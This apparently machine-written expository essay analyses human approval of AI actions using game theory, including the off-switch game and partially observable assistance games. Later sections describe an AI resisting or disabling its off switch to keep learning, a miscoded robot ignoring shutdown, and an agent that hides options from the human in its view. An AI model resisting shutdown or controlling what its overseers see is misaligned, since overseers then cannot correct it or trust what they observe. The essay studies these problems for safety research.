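# The value of human approval when overseer and agent each have private information

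## Approval, private information and the two ways of revealing it

Human approval is an arrangement in which a person reviews an action that an agent proposes, and allows or stops it. Its worth is hard to judge when each side knows something the other does not. Suppose a contractor is about to cut a doorway through an old wall. He has examined the wall and knows whether it is weak. The owner knows how much a delay would hurt her. Her lease may run out this month, or she may have all summer. Whether he should cut now or shore up the wall first depends on both facts, but each of them knows only one.

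The owner is the principal, the party whose interests the action should serve and who may review it. The contractor is the agent, the party that proposes or takes the action. An agent may also be an AI system. Economists call a party's private information its type, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines as a variable that summarizes what that party alone knows. The contractor's type is what he knows about the wall, so his two possible types are "weak wall" and "sound wall". The owner's two types are "hurried" and "patient". When principal and agent each hold relevant private information, the information is two-sided.

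*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced the usual way to analyze such situations, in which a player who does not know a fact assigns a probability to each possibility. The owner's prior belief is the probability she assigns to the wall being weak before the contractor acts, and her posterior belief is the probability she assigns after seeing what he does.

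Much of the theory gives private information to only one side. *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) defines the principal as the less informed player and the agent as the better informed one. The off-switch game, a well-known model of an AI that can wait for permission, instead gives private information only to the human. *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal* (Maskin and Tirole, 1990) analyzes contracts offered by a principal who has private information of her own. The contractor's situation most resembles the one in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a model of AI oversight in which the human privately knows what she values and the AI privately knows how good its proposal is.

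### What approval is worth

In this invented example, stopping to shore up the wall has a value of zero. Avoiding that delay by cutting at once is worth $16,000 to a hurried owner and $4,000 to a patient one. If the wall is weak, cutting also causes $12,000 in damage.

| Payoff from cutting at once | Hurried owner | Patient owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sound wall | +16 | +4 |
| Weak wall | +4 | −8 |

One wall in four is weak, half of all owners are hurried, and whether a wall is weak is independent of whether its owner is hurried. The contractor cares only about the owner's result, so the two have common payoffs and differ only in what they know. He can ask (some authors say "defer") by submitting the proposal and letting her allow or stop it. Asking reduces their shared payoff by 0.5 because it takes time.

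The value of approval is then

value of approval = best expected payoff with asking available − max(expected payoff of acting alone, payoff of not acting),

where the agent works out each payoff from what it knows at the time. Take a contractor who has found a weak wall. If he cuts without asking, he can expect ½(4) + ½(−8) = −2. If he stops, he gets 0. Now let him ask an owner who understands that he asks only about weak walls. A hurried owner tells him to go on, for a payoff of 4, and a patient owner stops him, for 0. The average is 2, or 1.5 after the cost of asking, so approval is worth 1.5 − max(−2, 0) = 1.5. On a sound wall both kinds of owner want him to continue. Acting alone brings 10 on average, a request would only subtract 0.5 from that, and the option to ask is worth nothing.

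Over many jobs, a contractor who never asks, cutting sound walls and stopping at weak ones, averages 7.5. One who asks only about weak walls averages 7.875. If he must instead send the owner the same form for every wall, she learns nothing about the wall from it and relies on her prior. Even a patient owner expects 4 − ¼(12) = +1 from cutting, so she signs. He then cuts weak walls as well as sound ones, every job bears the cost of asking, and the average drops to 6.5. With common payoffs, giving the agent the option to ask cannot make the best joint plan worse, but requiring approval can leave both parties worse off than having no approval at all.

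The value of approval depends partly on what the principal knows that the agent does not. If every owner were hurried, the contractor could predict her answer and would have no reason to seek it. The value also depends on the cost of asking, and a cost of 2 or more per request eliminates the gain on weak walls. It matters too whether the two want the same thing, since a contractor with a bonus for early completion may prefer not to raise the matter.

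The last is what the owner infers from being asked. Suppose the contractor asks about every weak wall and, out of caution, a fraction r of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the probability that a wall he asks about is weak is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75r). A patient owner should stop the work only if this probability is above one third, because only then does the expected damage exceed the 4 she gains by avoiding the delay. If r is above two thirds, the probability falls below that threshold, and even a perfectly rational patient owner approves the cutting of weak walls, because too many of the contractor's requests are about sound ones. A credible ask is a request that the principal rightly treats as evidence of what the agent knows. Tong suggests making requests scarce as one way to keep them informative.

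### Signalling, screening and equilibrium

Private information can be revealed in two ways, depending on who moves first. In signalling, the informed party moves first, and its move reveals some of what it knows. The classic example is a worker who acquires a degree before applying for a job. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that education separates able from less able workers only if the able ones need less money or effort to acquire it, since otherwise everyone would choose the same amount.

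In screening, the uninformed party moves first and sets choices or rules so that different types reveal themselves by what they choose. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001) gives the example of insurers who offer lower premiums in exchange for higher deductibles, which sorts customers into risk classes. An approval rule can work in the same way. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), for instance, *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026)

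 describes a principal who first commits to a rule that turns each level of reported confidence into a probability of approval, and an agent that then chooses what confidence to report.

Unlike a degree or a deductible, cheap talk costs nothing to send. It consists of messages that the listener cannot verify, such as Sobel's example of a phone message from an old friend. Cheap talk can still inform, because a listener who believes a false message may do something that hurts the speaker too.

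A rule is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting its information truthfully. A rule that grants full sick pay on the worker's word alone is not incentive compatible, since a healthy worker who wants a day off gains by claiming to be ill. The idea also matters for rules that don't ask for reports, because of a result called the revelation principle.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party can do better by changing only its own. Driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is driving on the left. An equilibrium need not be good. In Spence's example, able workers produce 2 and the others 1, and a unit of education costs the able half as much. An employer who pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units, and 1 to everyone else, sorts the workers perfectly for any y* between 1 and 2. Each of these thresholds gives an equilibrium, but the higher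 ones make able workers get more education for the same wage.

Parties with common payoffs can have this trouble too. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "optimal policy pair" for the two decision rules, one for each party, that together give the highest expected common payoff. For the contractor and the owner, that pair is "ask only about weak walls" and "if he asks, stop him unless you are in a hurry". Suppose instead that the owner signs whatever reaches her and the contractor knows it. On a weak wall a request would bring −2.5, so he stops the work himself and never asks. If he alone began asking about weak walls, patient owners would sign and get damaged walls. If she alone began to read requests as warnings, nothing would change, because no requests arrive. They stay at 7.5 and can reach 7.875 only if both change.

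The same thing can happen with ordinary speech. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that when speaker and listener have identical interests, the speaker reveals everything in one equilibrium, but that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a firm that must assign a new employee, Sally, to a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows her ability, the firm thinks high and low ability are equally likely, and both gain from a good match. If she tells the truth and the firm believes her, the payoffs in the example average 2 for the firm and 1.5 for Sally. If the firm ignores her and always assigns the undemanding job, the averages are 1.5 and 0.5.

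Farrell and Rabin call the babbling outcome absurd in a case like this one, because people who share a language start from the literal meaning of a statement and then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it. This argument is persuasive for a sentence such as "this wall is weak", but less so for a bare approval request, which has little literal meaning beyond "may I?" and gets the rest of its meaning from the agent's habits of asking.

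### Three obstacles

An owner may have quite different reasons for letting the contractor cut a weak wall that she would have wanted to save, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

The information may be impossible to pass on. A contractor who can only choose whether to ask for approval gives the owner at most a yes or a no, although the wall might have a dozen different faults, some of them trivial. He may not have time to explain them, or she may lack the training to understand. Few owners, in turn, could write down in advance how they would weigh every delay against every defect. Garber and colleagues prove that, with common payoffs and free communication, if one party can convey everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. Approval is therefore worthwhile when communication is too limited for the owner to tell the contractor everything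 that matters about her situation; if she could, she could delegate the decision to him, perhaps within limits, without reviewing each case.

A second possibility is that the principal receives the message but does not recognize it as evidence. The patient owner gets the form, consults her prior of one in four, and signs, as she would have if the contractor's request were routine. Tong lists several ways this can happen: the parties may have no common understanding of when the agent asks, the request may not be credible, or the interface may not present it as a warning. Garber and colleagues also study a human who draws no inference from the AI's deferring to her. They defend the assumption as realistic, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about what others would do. A shared convention about when the contractor asks would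 help this owner more than a longer form.

Finally, one party may have reason to mislead. Farrell and Rabin change their example so that Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability. She would now claim high ability in either case, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. A contractor who also sells shoring work is in a similar position when he reports a weak wall, and an owner can understand his report and still have reason to discount it. When the parties' interests partly overlap, some information can still be conveyed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the better-informed party then in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. To learn more, the owner needs evidence that the contractor could not produce if the wall were sound, or a contract that removes the contractor's gain from a false report.

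## The off-switch game: only the human has private information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) covers the simplest case, in which only the human has private information. A robot, which stands for any AI system, is considering an action. The human it serves knows the action's value to her, u, which may be positive or negative, but the robot does not.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her, for a payoff of u. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can tell her what it proposes and wait for her to either let it go ahead, for u, or switch it off, for 0. The robot aims to maximize her payoff, so the two have common payoffs.

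The game addresses an old worry that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

### Why waiting pays

Suppose first that the human never errs. She allows the action if u is zero or more and stops it otherwise, so waiting brings u when u is positive and 0 when it is negative. That is max(u, 0), and the robot's expected payoff from waiting is E[max(u, 0)], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs about u. Without asking, the best it can expect is the larger of E[u], from acting, and 0, from switching off. Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0. Both inequalities survive averaging, so

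E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The value of approval in this game is the difference between the two sides. Compared with acting at once, waiting avoids the losses from bad actions, which average E[max(−u, 0)]. Compared with switching off, it keeps the gains from good ones, which average E[max(u, 0)]. The value of approval is the smaller of these two amounts. It is positive whenever the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. If the robot is sure of the sign of u, waiting is exactly as good as its best alternative.

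Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she declines, the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the value of approval is 18 − 10 = 8. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice wants the hotel, but asking is still worth slightly more than booking at once, at 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 against 40.

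Behind this lies a general theorem about a single decision-maker, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone must choose an action f and can first learn, at no cost, which of several possibilities X is true. Then

Σ P(X) · max E[f | X] ≥ max E[f],

where each maximum runs over the available actions. The action that looks best now will still be available after the news arrives, so choosing later cannot be worse on average. In the off-switch game the news is the human's answer, which tells the robot the sign of u.

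Waiting helps the robot only if the human's answer depends on u. If the off switch were triggered at random, so that the robot proceeded with probability p whatever the value of u, waiting would have an expected payoff of p × E[u], which is never more than the larger of E[u] and 0.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases they use the softmax rule, under which

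probability that she allows the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/β)).

The error parameter β measures how unreliable the human is. She rarely errs when β is near zero, but when it is very large she allows or blocks an action with nearly equal probability. At values in between, she errs more often when less is at stake. With β = 10, for example, she allows an action worth 30 about 95 percent of the time, but one worth 5 only 62 percent of the time.

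How unreliable can she be before the robot should stop asking? Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove an exact threshold for a robot whose belief about u is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². It prefers to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

and at equality it is indifferent.

To prove this, it is enough by symmetry to consider positive μ, where the alternative to waiting is acting. Waiting and acting differ only when the human stops the robot, so the gain from waiting is −E[u / (1 + e^(u/β))]. The fraction equals e^(−u/2β) multiplied by u / (e^(u/2β) + e^(−u/2β)). Multiplying the bell curve for u by e^(−u/2β) rescales it and moves its center from μ to μ − σ²/2β. The remaining factor takes opposite values at u and −u, so its average is zero when the moved curve is centered on zero, which happens at μ = σ²/2β. With a larger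 μ, the average is positive and the gain from waiting is negative.

If σ = 20 and β = 10, the threshold is 400/20 = 20. One robot expects the action to be worth 10, and another expects 30.

| Expected payoff | μ = 10 | μ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 14.0 | 30.6 |
| Wait for a human with β = 10 | 12.1 | 29.2 |

The first robot should wait for the fallible human. The second should act, because it would gain only 0.6 from a perfect reviewer and would lose more than that from the human's mistakes.

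Bell curves and softmax errors are convenient assumptions, but not realistic ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) reduces the choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. These are enough if her error rate depends only on whether the action is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. Waiting then beats acting if the losses she would prevent exceed the gains she would block by mistake.

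In the hotel example, even a low error rate can cancel a small value of approval. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking about the first hotel is worth 18 − 26q, which beats booking at once as long as q is below 31 percent. Asking about the second hotel is worth 40.5 − 41q, so Rob books without asking if q is above 1.2 percent. Neth points out that a noisy channel might also turn Alice's "yes" into a "no", which affects Rob's calculation in the same way as a mistake by Alice.

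### Costly questions and costly messages

As in the contractor example, whether Rob asks depends on how much asking lowers the payoff. If each question lowered it by 1, Rob would still ask about the first hotel, where approval is worth 8, but not about the second, where it is worth 0.5.

In the games described so far, the human only responds to the robot. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), she first sends it a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from this list, compares a new recipe with her current best one, and then adopts the new recipe, keeps the old one or defers to her. If it defers, she makes the final choice, a step that ordinary signalling games lack.

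When messages are free, the conclusions match those of the original game. An uncertain robot always does best to defer if the human never errs, but a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a human who sometimes errs. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. As the theory predicts, the robot never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the human's tastes. It sometimes deferred under each of three methods that tracked uncertainty, and the results differed little between them.

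Suppose now that each message lowers the human's payoff in proportion to its length. The loss from messages she has already sent is the same whatever the robot does next, so only the extra message that deferring requires affects its decision. A robot with no uncertainty left then never defers, even to a human who never errs, because the extra message makes deferring worse than acting when the two would otherwise be equally good. An uncertain robot defers if the expected improvement is at least as large as the loss from the extra message. A designer who wants to preserve the off switch should therefore make it easy for people to state their preferences.

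The human's best choice is to send an honest message, because the robot is trying to maximize her payoff. However, a human who makes random errors can sometimes do better in a single round by sending a message that misleads the robot. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be the better choice over repeated rounds but leave the proof to later work.

Some apparent errors arise because the question forces a choice. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who must choose between two options she cannot rank. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which makes her look unreliable to the robot and weakens its reason to defer to her. Benavoli et al. propose letting people answer that they cannot choose.

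### When the robot has learned enough

The best-known objection is that the incentive to wait disappears as the robot learns. In the Gaussian case, this can happen quickly. If learning cuts σ from 20 to 10 while β stays at 10, the threshold drops from 20 to 5, and the robot that expected a value of 10 no longer waits.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends this to a robot that looks ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a reply by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to Russell's research group at Berkeley. Suppose an AI has narrowed the possible human goals to two, which it considers equally likely. With invented numbers, its best compromise would score 40 on either goal, while the humans, who know which goal is right, would score 70 if they switched it off and carried on alone. If those were the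 only options, it would prefer to be switched off. But it may also be able to avoid the switch, study the humans until it knows the goal, and then pursue that goal itself for a score of 95, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off before it has learned the goal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about u in their game. They write that if there were other sources, a robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

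One reply is that a robot that has learned what she wants no longer needs her permission. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related game in which the human gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. If its model of her is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of her preferences serves her at least as well in every round as one that always obeys, and better overall if she sometimes gives poor orders. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

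Arbital accepts that if designers knew how to build an AI whose learning would reliably end at the right values, they could simply let it learn. The dispute is over what happens if the learning ends at the wrong values. The AI would then be just as sure of itself, and it would no longer see any reason to leave the off switch alone when people most needed to use it. The theorem about waiting is sound, but it offers little protection against this failure.

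Designers might try to keep the robot uncertain by making it believe that human behavior reveals nothing more about the right goal, but this undermines its reason for deferring, which is that humans act on knowledge it lacks. They could also exaggerate its uncertainty, which strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces the value it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

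*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests a reason to comply that does not depend on learning anything. An agent that cares about respecting a person's preferences may distinguish between complying with her request to stop and blocking it, even if what follows is the same either way. This reason could remain once the robot is no longer uncertain, but only if it already understands and cares about such requests.

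### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses an example to show the harm a single programming error can do. A robot chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error makes the −50 look like +54. The error and the bad state coincide in 5 percent of games, causing an average loss of 2.5 per game across all games. This is more than the human can gain from any game, since the most a game can yield is 2.

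An off switch partway along the risky route does not help. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but only between +2 and +54. Both are positive, so the human's instruction to shut down cannot persuade it to stop. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if the possibilities it considers include the one in which it is wrong.

If the designers instead hard-wire the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe route and press the switch if the robot disobeys. She then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This approach fails if the faulty robot can bypass the switch. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. Carey considers this feasible but does not construct one.

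Milli and colleagues studied a subtler fault, in which the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. For instance, a booking assistant whose model included price and location but not noise would take Alice's refusal of a cheap central hotel for a mistake. Robots with such gaps obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to a robot's model made it more obedient and did no lasting harm, which is a reason to err toward including more features.

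They also propose a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain those orders. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. The test improved results when features were missing from the model and did not worsen long-run results when none were. Carey responds with the example of a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The robot sees the human choose the good action, which its model predicts perfectly, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action every time.

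Neth questions the robot's reasoning rather than its data. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it, and if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. The guarantee therefore fails, though a robot that updates well most of the time might rarely meet such situations.

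A designer who finds these conditions too demanding can try to build deference into the AI directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of utilities for the AI and proves that they are enough to make it accept correction and shutdown in a version of the game.

In the original game, the human knows u exactly, so nothing the robot has observed could change her answer. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption and let the robot have private information too.

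## The file-deletion game: shared aims, separate knowledge

In Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, the agent can act, switch itself off, or ask the human, just as the robot could in the original game. Before the agent moves, it and the human each observe part of the situation, and neither necessarily sees all of it. Both still receive the same payoff, asking carries no penalty, and the human is perfectly rational.

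In the main example, a human wants an AI agent to delete some files from her computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the agent does not. The agent generates code and can see whether it is legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The human cannot see which type it is, and the agent can only ask "shall I run it?" Each version and each type of code is equally likely, and the two are independent. If the code does not run, the payoff is 0.

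| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one. The expected payoff depends on who decides.

| Arrangement | When the code runs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | Never | 0 |
| The agent decides alone | Legacy code, on either version | 0.5 |
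| The human decides every case | Version 2.0, with either code | 1 |
| The agent runs legacy code and asks only about modern code | Every case except modern code on version 1.0 | 1.75 |
| The two pool all they know | Only when code and version match | 2 |

An agent acting alone would gain an average of 1 from running legacy code and 0 from running modern code, so it runs only legacy code and earns an average of ½ × 1 = 0.5. If it asks every time, the human learns nothing about the code. Running it would lose an average of 1 with version 1.0 and gain an average of 2 with version 2.0, so she approves only with version 2.0, which earns an average of ½ × 2 = 1. Under the mixed plan, the code runs in three of the four cases and earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

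Garber and colleagues prove that the mixed plan is the best available. The agent therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human who shares its aims. This cannot happen in the original off-switch game, where the human knows everything the robot knows.

The whole gain of 0.75 over asking every time comes from legacy code on version 1.0. If the agent asked about legacy code, the human would refuse only on version 1.0, where legacy code works. The agent does not know her version, but it knows that any refusal of legacy code would be a mistake, so it proceeds without asking. It asks about modern code because any refusal would be right.

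The option to ask is worth 1.75 − 0.5 = 1.25 here, by the definition of the value of approval. A rule requiring approval every time would be worth only 0.5.

The human and the agent cannot reach 2 without a better way to communicate. The payoff table has four cases, so there are 16 possible sets of cases in which the code could run. By combining the agent's choices with the human's answers, the pair can achieve all of these sets except the table's two diagonals. The ideal plan, which runs the code only in the two cases with gains, is one of those diagonals. Their best available plan also runs the code in the case with the mildest loss, −1. If the agent could say "legacy" or "modern" when it asked, they would reach 2.

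### What a request conveys

A human who knows the agent's plan learns one bit from whether the agent asks. In the file-deletion game, she learns from a request that the code is modern. This happens not to change her answers, since she would refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0 anyway.

A smaller game from Garber and colleagues shows how a request for approval can carry information. The human and the agent each privately see a number, either 1 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. A human who ignored the meaning of a request would always approve, because acting is worth 0.5 on average. In one of the best plans, the agent acts without asking when it sees a 1 and asks when it sees a 2. A human who knows this approves if her own number is 1 and refuses if it is 2. The action then goes ahead in three of the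 four cases, and the average payoff is (2 − 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, which is 0.25 more than if she ignored the meaning of the request.

A request can convey only one bit, so the agent has to choose which distinction to communicate. The best choice depends on what the human already knows, which explains several of the stranger results below.

### When one party can decide everything

An observation is redundant if it adds no information about the situation beyond what the other party has observed. Formally, the agent's observation is redundant if it is statistically independent of the state of the world given the human's observation. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always asks, and if the human's observation is redundant, there is one in which the agent never asks.

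To see why, suppose first that the human sees everything the agent sees. She could work out what the agent would have done under any plan and produce the same outcome herself, so nothing is lost if the agent always asks. Now suppose she can't see the agent's observation, but it is only a noisy copy of something she has seen. The noise adds no information about the world, so a plan that depends on it can do no better than her own decision.

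The original off-switch game is a special case, but the result holds even when neither party knows the whole truth. For example, a doctor and an assistant might both be unsure of a diagnosis, and the doctor could still decide alone if the assistant had read only part of the file the doctor had read.

In the file-deletion game, neither observation is redundant. The human's is more valuable, since she would earn 1 by deciding alone and the agent only 0.5, but this does not justify giving her every decision. If either player had both observations, that player could decide everything, for a payoff of 2. The agent would therefore always ask if the human could also read the code's label, but never ask if it could look up the version number itself.

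### Better-informed humans, fewer requests

An agent should not necessarily ask more often as the human learns more, although these extremes suggest it should. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant in which the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Payoff from running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
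| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses when she sees a 1, because running the code would then lose on average, whichever types the agent asks about. The agent's best plan is to ask every time. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

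Suppose the human can now see the full version number. If the agent still asked every time, she would refuse on version 1.0 and approve on the other two, for an average of (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. They do better if the agent runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, which raises the average to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3. Giving the human more information therefore makes both better off and halves how often the agent asks.

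Her new knowledge matters most for type B, which is disastrous on version 1.0 and useful on version 1.1. To use it, she must refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 1.1. But she cannot tell which type she has been asked about, so she would give the same answers for type A, blocking a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allowing a loss of 2 on version 1.1. When she saw only the first digit, she refused both older versions, so asking her about type A was a good way to avoid the loss.

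Garber and colleagues explain the result in terms of the sets of cases in which the pair can act. With the full version number, the pair can run the code in every case except type B on version 1.0. That set is better than any they could reach before, and reaching it requires fewer requests. In another game, the best new set might require more requests, because there is no fixed relation between a set's value and the number of requests needed to reach it.

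A designer who requires review in every case would still benefit from telling the human more, but the gain would be 1/6 instead of 1/3.

### Less-informed agents and narrow channels

Giving the agent less information, so that it relies more on the human, can also backfire. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an agent can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, at some risk of adding new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The agent sees whether the code has few, some or many bugs, each equally likely.

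| Payoff from attempting the fix | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An agent that can distinguish all three levels fixes the code without asking when there are many bugs and asks otherwise. When asked, novices approve and experts refuse. The agent therefore makes every fix that helps and none that hurts, for an expected payoff of 11/6.

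Now suppose the agent can no longer tell "some" from "many". If it asked about this merged category, experts would refuse, which would avoid a loss of 1 but miss a gain of 2. The agent therefore does better to go ahead without asking in this category, and asks only when there are few bugs. The payoff falls to 5/3, and the agent asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds.

Messages can have similar effects. Garber and colleagues let each party send one message, without penalty, before the agent moves. If there are too few possible messages for a party to report everything it knows, the agent may ask for approval less often than it would with no messages.

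In one version of the game, the agent has three possible observations. If it can't send any messages, it always asks the human, for a payoff of 7.5. With two messages available, it uses them to tell the human which of two observations it has made, and acts without asking after the third, for 9.75. With three, it can report every observation, and always asking is optimal again, at 10.25. The first two observations can be arbitrarily rare, so giving the agent two messages instead of none can change it from always asking to almost never asking. The published payoffs leave a tie, because with two messages the agent could also earn 9.75 by always asking and using one message for two of its observations. Slightly raising one entry in the payoff table breaks the tie, so the conclusion still holds.

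Restricting the human's messages can also reduce the number of requests. In another of their games, the human can send the agent one bit before it chooses. The agent then asks in two fifths of cases and acts without asking in one fifth, and the payoff is 1.3. If she can send nothing, the agent asks in only one fifth of cases, and the payoff drops to 1. But it switches itself off in the rest and never acts without asking, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how often an agent bypasses a human.

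### When more information helps

The optimal payoff never falls when either party learns more, though the number of requests can. This extends the theorem that free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker, but with two parties "more information" needs a careful definition.

A garbling is a possibly random rule that turns the pair of observations into a new pair. It is independent if each party's new observation depends only on that party's old one and some private noise. It is coordinated if a shared random draw, unrelated to the state of the world, first selects which independent garbling to apply. One information structure is more informative than another if a coordinated garbling turns the first into the second.

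Garber and colleagues show that one structure does at least as well as another in every off-switch game of this kind if and only if it is more informative in this sense. They derive this from a theorem in Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya's *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (2010). The "if" direction is easy to see, because two parties with the better information could each blur their own observations and then follow the plan they would have used with the worse information. They don't need the shared random draw, since at least one of its outcomes does no worse than the average, and they can agree on that outcome beforehand.

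The game with two numbers shows why the garbling must be coordinated. Its best payoff was 0.75, but the payoff rises to 1 if the human instead learns only whether the numbers match and the agent learns nothing. This is a garbling because anyone with both old observations could calculate the new ones. Although the change seems to discard information, the human now knows exactly when to act, so the agent always asks. Whether the numbers match depends on both old observations, so neither player could have worked it out alone.

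For messages the argument is simpler. A larger set of messages cannot lower the optimal payoff, because the parties can ignore the extra ones.

All this assumes the human understands what a request implies. If she relies only on her own observation, learning more can lower the payoff, as another game from Garber and colleagues shows. All six cases are equally likely.

| Payoff from acting | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
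|---|---|---|
| Human's situation 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Human's situation 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Human's situation 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the human knows only whether she is in situation 3, she approves in the other two, where acting gains 1/4 on average. The agent asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can distinguish all three situations, she refuses in situation 2, where acting loses 1/2 on average. The agent can then do no better than to ask every time, and the payoff falls to (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. A human who understood that the agent asks only when it sees A would approve in situation 2, and the payoff would stay at 1/2.

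Giving the agent more information still cannot hurt in this setting, because the human's behavior is fixed and the agent faces an ordinary decision problem in which she is part of the environment. However, the three-version and bug-fixing results hold even if she ignores what requests imply, because her best answers in those games are the same ones she would give from her own observation alone. So some of the odd behavior does not depend on requests acting as signals.

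### Agents that hide things from the human

In the last example, the agent would serve the human better if it could stop her from telling situations 1 and 2 apart. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this kind of behavior in a broader class of common-payoff games where the agent can influence what the human sees. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same reward but give the human a more informative view.

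In their main example, a human lists the available versions of CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. There are ten versions, and some of the available ones are incompatible with her other software. Only the agent can see which. It cannot speak to her, but it can remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then installs one, for a payoff of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. If she picks at random from the full list, she succeeds one time in three. If the agent removes the four that would fail, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know the agent edited the list. Emmons and colleagues show that the agent hides versions in every optimal policy pair for this game.

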